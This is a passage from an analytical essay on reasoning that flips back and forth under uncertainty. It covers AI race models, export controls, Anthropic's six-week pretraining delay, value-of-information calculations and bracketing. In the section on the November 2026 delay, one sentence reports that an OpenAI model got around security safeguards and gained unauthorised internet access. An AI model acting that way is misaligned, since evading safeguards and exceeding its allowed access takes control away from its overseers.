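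The verdict also flips for someone who makes the realistic assumption that rivals take different numbers of reasoning steps, but much less depends on the later flips. If people take 1.5 steps on average, someone who takes one step expects 50% of the others to enter, and someone who takes two expects 80%. For three, four and five steps, the figures are 55%, 61% and 58%. They approach the market's capacity, where entering and staying out are about equally good.

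Language models seem to reason further ahead than most people in such games. In *Strategizing with AI* (2025), Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues had several models play versions of the guessing game against opponents described as having varying levels of sophistication. Most models chose lower numbers than human players had, and they adapted to the description of their opponents. But they failed to find the best choice in the two-player game, which is zero whatever the other player does. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these results are a poor guide to how AI systems would now reason about each other.

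### When your own inclination is the evidence

A ladder can have the same structure even when no rival replies. In a puzzle called Death in Damascus, which the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed in 1978, a man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. Death will go to the city listed in his appointment book, which is based on very reliable predictions of where people will be. The man can stay in Damascus or travel to Aleppo.

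If he is inclined to go to Aleppo, he has evidence that the entry in the book is "Aleppo", so he should stay. Once he is inclined to stay, he has evidence that the entry is "Damascus", so he should go. The entry stays the same throughout, but each change in his inclination gives him new evidence about it, which reverses the verdict.

Brian Skyrms, in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), treats deciding as gradual. A person moves some way towards the option that looks better, treats their new inclination as evidence, and compares the options again. Suppose the man values survival at 100 and the journey at −10. If he is 5% inclined to go to Aleppo, and takes that as the chance that Death will be there, staying is worth 5 and going is worth 95 − 10 = 85.

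If each point of difference moves his inclination by 0.2 percentage points, the difference of 80 raises it from 5% to 21%. The next comparison raises it to about 31%, and it gradually approaches 45%, where the two options are equally good. If each point moved it by more than one percentage point, he would overshoot 45% by more each time, like the four firms.

Settling at 45% ends the reversals but does not save him. If the book predicts what he finally does, he will die wherever he goes. Deliberation can only bring him to an inclination, here 45%, that further thought gives him no reason to change.

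### Racing to build AI

In AI competition, how one team responds to its rivals can affect how safe the technology is as well as who gets it first. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 0, a team values a rival's safe victory as much as its own, and at 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

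Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and one is ahead by 0.2. If both start with full safety, the follower can win by cutting its safety to just below 0.8. The leader replies by cutting its own a little, the follower cuts again, and so on. The follower stops when it would rather let the leader win than take any more risk. At that point the leader's level of safety equals its lead divided by enmity, or 1 if that is lower:

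| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 62.5% |

Each team always responds to its rival by reducing safety. Only an outsider's verdict on helping one of the teams can flip. In this model, helping the leader makes the world safer because it widens the lead, while helping the follower makes it less safe until the follower has overtaken the leader.

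The model also implies that more information can be dangerous. Two teams that know they are equally capable will cut their safety to nothing. Armstrong and his co-authors found that the risk rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, and even about their own. But the model leaves out agreements, and rivals can't enforce an agreement they can't check, so it doesn't show that companies should hide their safety measures from each other.

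In later models by Robert Trager and co-authors, successful safety research can raise the total risk. If it makes AI of a given ability less dangerous, developers may respond by building something more capable. Suppose better safety methods would cut the risk from 10% to 6%, but developers respond by building a stronger system with a risk of 11%. Their response adds 5 percentage points of risk, compared with the 4 that the safety methods would have removed, so b is 1.25. Nobody has measured b for AI.

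The evidence that racing provokes more racing is mostly testimony. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, so the admission goes against his own interest and deserves some weight, but he doesn't say how large the effect is.

### Export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, mainly to keep its own lead. In the race model, this could make AI safer or more dangerous. If the controls raise the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity stays at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 40%. If they also raise enmity to 0.8, the chance is 62.5%, slightly higher than without the controls. The controls reduce the risk only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity and the leader uses its extra lead for safety.

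Responses to export controls include redesigned chips, smuggling, more efficient software and a larger Chinese chip industry. After the first broad controls in October 2022, Nvidia sold China a modified chip, the H800, that complied with them. The Chinese company DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 of these chips. By then the United States had responded by banning the H800 too.

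In a 2025 report for CNAS, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. To turn this into a value for b, we would need to know how many chips China would have bought without the controls. At the median, smuggling offset 14% of the controls' effect if they would otherwise have kept out a million chips, and 70% if they would have kept out only 200,000. In both cases b is below 1, so smuggling alone would weaken the controls without reversing their effect on China's supply of chips.

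The slower responses are harder to measure. Export controls give Chinese companies a reason to build their own chip factories, which could eventually leave China with more chips than if the United States had kept selling them. Amodei says that American models are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese ones, but nobody knows how large the gap would be without the controls. One commenter on LessWrong thinks that Chinese companies have started to fall behind because Anthropic and OpenAI have made it harder to use their models' output to train new ones. If so, chips don't explain all of the recent change in the gap.

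Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping the controls. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's view that America should first pause its own AI research to show China it is serious, then negotiate. If China still seems determined to race, America should resume as slowly as it can without losing and look for ways to slow China down. Much of this disagreement is about how China would respond to a pause, and neither side has direct evidence.

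### Slowing down and the delay of November 2026

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes slowing down as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each company does better by racing, whatever the others do, although they would all prefer that everyone slowed down. A purely selfish company would therefore never change its verdict. But a company that fears disaster enough may prefer slowing down together to racing ahead alone, and the right choice then depends on what it expects the others to do.

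On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model (the first and broadest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Rivals might use the time to catch up, which would offset some of the benefit, or they might slow down too. If they matched 30% of each Anthropic slowdown, and Anthropic matched 30% of each of theirs, the total would grow to 1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + …, or about 1.4 times the original delay.

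Amodei expects rivals to copy good practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He says that when new employees tell the companies they turned down that a responsible practice led them to choose Anthropic, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is running two races at once, and that others copy its rush towards superintelligence as well as its safety practices. Amodei's account is plausible for practices that help with hiring, but giving up weeks of progress is a much larger sacrifice.

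Recent events don't show whether rivals would follow. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders published an essay on the same day that echoed Amodei's concerns and proposed limits on how intelligent AI should become, but proposing limits is not the same as slowing down. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Axios describes an earlier pause, which Sam Altman said a security breach had forced on the company. So OpenAI has slowed down in response to its own accidents, but there is no clear case of it slowing down because Anthropic did.

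People also disagree about how much Anthropic's pause achieves. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. In the AI Futures Project's model, the pause delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

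In the same model, a waiting period makes a bigger difference. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland reports estimates for two milestones, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence:

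| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60–90 in Lifland's estimates) | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

A 14-day wait does more than a six-week delay because it applies to every new model rather than just one. The effect is still limited because researchers can keep using the best model already deployed, which is only slightly behind. These estimates come from the same model, so their agreement is not independent support.

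The two-to-three-day figure does not measure how rivals respond, and it weakens the case against the delay as well as the case for it. If continued research means that the delay adds only a few days of safety, Anthropic probably also loses much less than six weeks of its lead, and rivals have less chance to overtake it. The strongest case for the delay is the security and alignment work that Anthropic does in the meantime, which a forecast of arrival dates leaves out.

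In the discussion of StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley explains why a company might refuse to stop alone. Suppose it sees an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds AI quickly and a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone lowers the chance from 80% to 60%. But if a joint slowdown would raise it to, say, 90%, stopping is better if rivals are more than two-thirds likely to join.

A temporary delay requires much less confidence that rivals will join. Suppose the company can start again if nobody follows, and the failed attempt lowers its chance of a good outcome by only two percentage points, to 78%. The delay is then worthwhile if the chance that rivals will join is above one in six. On these made-up figures, a company could be right to pause for six weeks to see whether rivals join, even if it would be wrong to stop for good.

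This works only if rivals believe that the delay is real. Another commenter asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. A third replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on such a public deception. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic itself has said a pause would hold only if the leading companies took part and could credibly show that they had slowed down. In Fortune (2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, calls for predictable, verifiable pacing across all the leading companies. Without that, a company that slows down can't tell whether its rivals have ignored the delay or never believed in it.

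## Deciding when to stop deliberating and act

Bostrom's voting ladder ends because he ran out of energy to continue it. A better reason to stop is that further thought would take more time and effort than it is worth. This can be true while the verdict is still uncertain, so people can act without reaching the end of a ladder.

More thought helps only if it might change the decision. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* uses the example of a health policy that is worth adopting if it prevents more than 500 strokes. If researchers already know that it will prevent between 600 and 900, a more exact figure has no value for that decision.

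### The most that further thought could be worth

Suppose a person can either act or do nothing, and doing nothing is worth zero. They estimate that acting is worth s, and the true value follows a bell curve around s with a standard deviation of σ. If s is positive, they would act now and expect to gain s. If they could learn the true value first, they would act only when it was positive, and would gain sΦ(s/σ) + σφ(s/σ) on average. Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the normal distribution function used earlier. The difference between the two is the most that complete deliberation could be worth:

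σ × φ(s/σ) − |s| × Φ(−|s|/σ)

The last factor is the chance that the current sign is wrong. The formula is the same when s is negative, except that the person then gains by taking good actions they would have missed.

If σ is 2 and s is 1, the sign is wrong 31% of the time, and acting does an average of 1.28 units of harm in those cases. A complete answer would avoid that harm, so it is worth 0.31 × 1.28, or about 0.40. If s is 3, the sign is wrong 7% of the time and the average harm is 0.88, so a complete answer is worth about 0.06.

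Further deliberation can't be worth more than removing all uncertainty would be, so a person can use that value as a ceiling without knowing how their deliberation will go. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* applies the same idea to medical trials. Researchers calculate what the next stage would be worth if it removed all uncertainty, and they stop the trial if even that is too little to justify running the stage.

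How much is lost by waiting often depends on the value of the action. If waiting shrinks all the benefits and harms by the same percentage, a person with an estimate of 1 could sacrifice up to 28% of them for a complete answer. With an estimate of 3, the limit is about 2%. Someone with a negative estimate wouldn't act anyway, so they lose little except their own time by deliberating, unless the chance to act later disappears.

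The weakest part of the calculation is the estimate of σ, which has to include considerations nobody has thought of. If σ is 4 instead of 2, a complete answer is worth about 1.15 when s is 1 and 0.52 when s is 3. The second figure is about nine times what it was when σ was 2. A person who feels sure enough to stop may have underestimated how much they are missing.

### Partial and biased deliberation

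Real deliberation rarely gives a complete answer. *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem* (Bickel, 2008) describes an oil company considering a well with an expected profit of $10 million and a standard deviation of $20 million. Knowing the well's exact value would be worth almost $4 million. A seismic survey costs $2 million and its results have a correlation of 0.5 with the true value, so it might seem half as good as a complete answer and just about worth its price.

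The survey is worth much less, about $0.8 million if the company cares only about average profit. It would typically move the company's estimate by 0.5 × $20 million, or $10 million. Bickel shows that partial information is worth as much as complete information with this smaller spread.

The same calculation applies to deliberation that removes part of the variance. In this table σ is 2:

| Present estimate | Complete answer | Removes half the variance | Removes a quarter |
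|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.009 | 0.0004 |

These figures apply to people who interpret what they find correctly. Suppose someone with an estimate of 1 looks only for objections, and their new estimate is always 2 below the true value. Their investigation is then worth about 0.01 instead of 0.40, because they reject so many good actions. If the new estimate is always 3 too low, they would do better to act without investigating.

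A deliberator who looks only one step ahead can also stop too early. Say the running total is 3, and each further consideration will add or subtract 2 with equal probability. The next one cannot change the verdict, so a deliberator looking one step ahead would stop there. But there is a one-in-four chance that the next two will bring the total to −1, so finding both is worth 0.25.

### The value of contemplation

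Lewis suggests calling this the value of contemplation, since a person may have all the relevant facts and still not know how to put them together. He imagines being about to donate to the Against Malaria Foundation when a philosopher points out how much the long-term effects might matter. It would be unwise to assume without thinking that these effects cancel out, or to think for a few minutes, decide that they probably do, and donate. The same conclusion would be fine after a thousand years of thought, or if he had only a few minutes. His mistake would be to stop when he could keep thinking and doing so would likely help.

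He would choose which question to think about by multiplying how much each one matters by how much an hour's work would improve his answer. The formula gives a similar ranking. Suppose a donation has an estimated value of 10. An hour spent on the number of deaths it prevents would typically move the estimate by 2, and an hour on its effects on economic growth would move it by 10. The first hour is worth almost nothing, because it is very unlikely to change the decision, while the second is worth about 0.8. An hour on Lewis's distant hurricane is worth nothing, because it would not move the estimate.

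In the earlier example based on Lewis's question about growth, the estimate was +20 with a standard deviation of 100, and a week of thought would typically move it by about 31. That week is worth about 5, while a complete answer would be worth about 31, the most that further thought could be worth. So it can be sensible to spend a week on a question even if it will still be far from settled afterward.

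Phil Trammell, one of the economists behind the growth model, is less optimistic about short periods of thought. In a passage Lewis quotes, Trammell says that people should ponder only if they expect to separate better options from worse ones soon enough to make pondering worthwhile. Otherwise they should choose immediately. He thinks a person's guesses are no better than chance for some period of thought, which may last thousandths of a second or thousands of years. Lewis expects this period to be short even for hard questions because of the forecasting record discussed earlier, but that record is weak evidence about the far future. In practice, if a month of work has barely moved a person's estimate, another month of the same work probably won't move it much either.

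### Keeping the option to change course

Bostrom said he had no crisp answer for what to do about undiscovered crucial considerations, but one of his suggestions was not to act hastily, particularly in irreversible ways.

Suppose a policy has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good a year and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm a year, so its expected value is +2 units a year. The decision covers two years. By the end of the first year, everyone will know whether the policy is good, whether or not they have tried it.

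| Choice | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt it now, with no way back | +2 | +2 | +4 |
| Wait, then adopt it only if it is good | 0 | +6 | +6 |
| Adopt it now, and drop it if it is bad | +2 | +6 | +8 |

Being able to drop the policy has an option value of 4 units, the difference between the first row and the last. If the policy is irreversible, waiting is better than adopting it now, even though its expected value is positive. If people can reverse it, they should start immediately, so uncertainty about whether the policy will do good or harm is not always a reason to wait.

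Waiting has no advantage if nobody learns anything, because the second year is then worth only +2, half as much as adopting the policy at once. The advantage also disappears if the opportunity is too likely to close. With a 40% chance that it is gone after a year, waiting is worth 0.6 × 6 = 3.6, which is less than the 4 from adopting at once. Rivals who use the delay to catch up can also remove the advantage.

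Sometimes waiting is irreversible. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because someone who declines to play loses nothing, while a patient who keeps postponing surgery may die of the disease. Here, as in the rest of the paper, Bostrom counts only people alive now. The surgery comparison is much weaker if the aim is to reduce existential risk, because humanity can usually recover from a late start. The rule "avoid irrevocable acts" therefore doesn't settle a dispute about AI until people agree on whose losses count.

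### Can more thinking make things worse?

Bostrom also recommended investing in analysis to find the missing considerations. The case for this is stronger when many people face the same question. If research costs 1 unit and is worth 0.08 units to each foundation, it is not worth buying for one foundation, but it is worth 8 units if a hundred can use it. He also suggested building civilisation's capacity to deliberate wisely, with less emphasis on gaining power and more on using it well. This would help with ladders nobody has met yet. It is hard to improve deliberation without also increasing power, though, because an institution that gives good advice gains influence and may use it badly. Bostrom accepted that a later crucial consideration could count against this suggestion too.

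A more general objection is that information can be dangerous. Kirk (2026), in *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information*, studies situations in which people's beliefs can trigger a permanent collapse, such as a bankruptcy or a revolt. Suppose depositors will empty a bank, and so destroy it, if they think it is more than 50% likely to be insolvent. They now put the chance at 30%, so the bank survives if they learn nothing more. Publishing an accurate audit would have a 30% chance of destroying it.

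Kirk concludes that more precise information makes collapse more likely in such cases. But the result depends on what people already believe. If the depositors think insolvency is 70% likely, they will empty the bank unless an audit clears it, so the audit gives the bank a 30% chance of surviving. The danger also arises because someone who publishes an alarming analysis can't control who acts on it, whereas a person who studies a question privately can still decide to do nothing.

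DiGiovanni's worry about the side effects of learning applies even to private study. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* replies that we should compare learning with an equally modest activity, such as resting. Learning sometimes goes wrong in every field, but people can still find mixes of study and rest that work better than never studying, and it is unclear why altruism should be the exception. This reply works well for private study but is less convincing for a large research programme, which changes what many other people believe and do.

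### Goals that are easier to judge

Another way to shorten a ladder is to aim for a more manageable goal. Bostrom compares the problem to chess. A player cannot calculate every line to the end of the game, so they look some moves ahead and then judge the position by its pieces, their mobility and the safety of the king. He looks for similar "signposts" in ethics.

A good signpost must be easy to recognise from a distance, and people must have strong reason to think more of it is better. "Maximise expected value" fails the first test because it doesn't help in judging a particular action. "Maximise the number of people in this room" is easy to recognise, but people have no strong reason to think a fuller room is better. Bostrom's own rule of thumb is to maximise the probability of an outcome that is at least acceptable, meaning one without an existential catastrophe. This is still very abstract,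 so he also suggests more specific signposts, including international peace and progress on keeping AI under control.

Signposts are harder to find for the long-term future than for chess. Chess players know that a queen is valuable because people have finished an enormous number of games, but nobody has seen how the long-term future turns out. Bostrom is unsure whether even preventing small disasters is good or bad, since a small disaster might prompt safeguards against a larger one. In 2014 he thought that growth of the effective altruism movement looked robustly good, but the later worry that warnings about AI encouraged people to found AI companies applies to some of that movement's work. Signposts are still useful because people can test one thoroughly and then use it for many decisions, but verdicts about which signposts to trust can also reverse repeatedly.

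Weighing several moral views helps prevent a different kind of reversal, in which a person changes their whole plan whenever another moral standard seems slightly more convincing. In Bostrom's moral parliament, each view sends delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain over what to do. Suppose 60% of a person's delegates care about the whole future and 40% care about people alive now. If the first group cannot decide whether growth is good, it can let the second group spend this year's money on malaria in return for support on a question where the first group does have a clear view. Bargaining does not help resolve a factual dispute on which every delegate is equally unsure.

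Bostrom's suggestion to favour nearer objectives follows the same logic. If a person keeps reversing their view of what altruism requires, they should give more weight to their other values until that view settles. This is reasonable for someone who has other values, but it gives no reason to think the nearer objective is better for the world.

### Bracketing

In *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), Kollin, Clifton and colleagues try to supply such a reason. Bracketing means setting aside the effects a person cannot assess and deciding based on the rest. It doesn't assume that the excluded effects cancel out.

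The main example compares a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation with one to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. The malaria donation is worth 10 to a child it saves, and the Make-A-Wish donation is worth 1 to a child whose wish it grants. Future generations get −100 if humanity depletes its resources and +50 if it doesn't. The chance of depletion is 30% after the Make-A-Wish donation, but could reasonably be anything from 30% to 80% after the malaria donation.

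The Make-A-Wish donation then has an expected value of 6, while the malaria donation's is between −60 and +15. The two are incomparable in the sense described earlier. Bracketing sets aside future generations and compares 10 for the malaria donation with 1 for Make-A-Wish, so it favours the malaria donation.

There are two ways to decide what to set aside. The bottom-up version excludes each individual for whom the comparison is unclear, which can go badly wrong. Suppose project A gives 10 units of good to either Ann or Bob, project B gives 20 to the other, and nobody has any idea who gets which. Project A also gives Carol 1 unit. Either way, B does 20 units of good in total and A does 11. But it is unclear which project is better for Ann, and equally unclear for Bob, so the bottom-up version excludes both and chooses A because it is better for Carol.

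The top-down version uses the largest groups of people for which the comparison is clear. Here the group is all three people, and B wins. Kollin and colleagues prefer this version for that reason, but *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) defends the bottom-up version.

Top-down bracketing has problems too. It gives no answer when different groups favour different actions. It can also rank A above B, B above C and C above A, because it excludes different people from each comparison. Someone who followed such a ranking one trade at a time could end up paying to get back to where they started. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by first ruling out plans that are clearly worse overall, but their method sometimes contradicts bracketing's ranking of two options.

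Kollin and colleagues think bracketing favours helping people in the near future, because we are usually more ignorant about distant effects. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any plausible amount of imprecision defeats the case for focusing on the long term. For example, they think no reasonable range of estimates would go as low as 0.001 lives saved per $100 spent on reducing AI risk. Kollin and colleagues answer that work to reduce catastrophic risks can backfire in many ways. Cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence, and research on new pathogens might help someone build a weapon. These possibilities are a good reason to doubt a confident estimate, but they don't show that we can't assess any distant effects.

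The main drawback of bracketing is that the excluded effects may be much larger than the ones that remain. In the donation example, the malaria donation is better overall only if it leaves the chance of depletion below 36%. At 30% it is better by 9 units, but at 80% it is worse by 66. Research showing whether the true chance was above or below 36% would settle the choice. Kollin and colleagues admit that their method may not recommend gathering such information, even when it seems clearly necessary.
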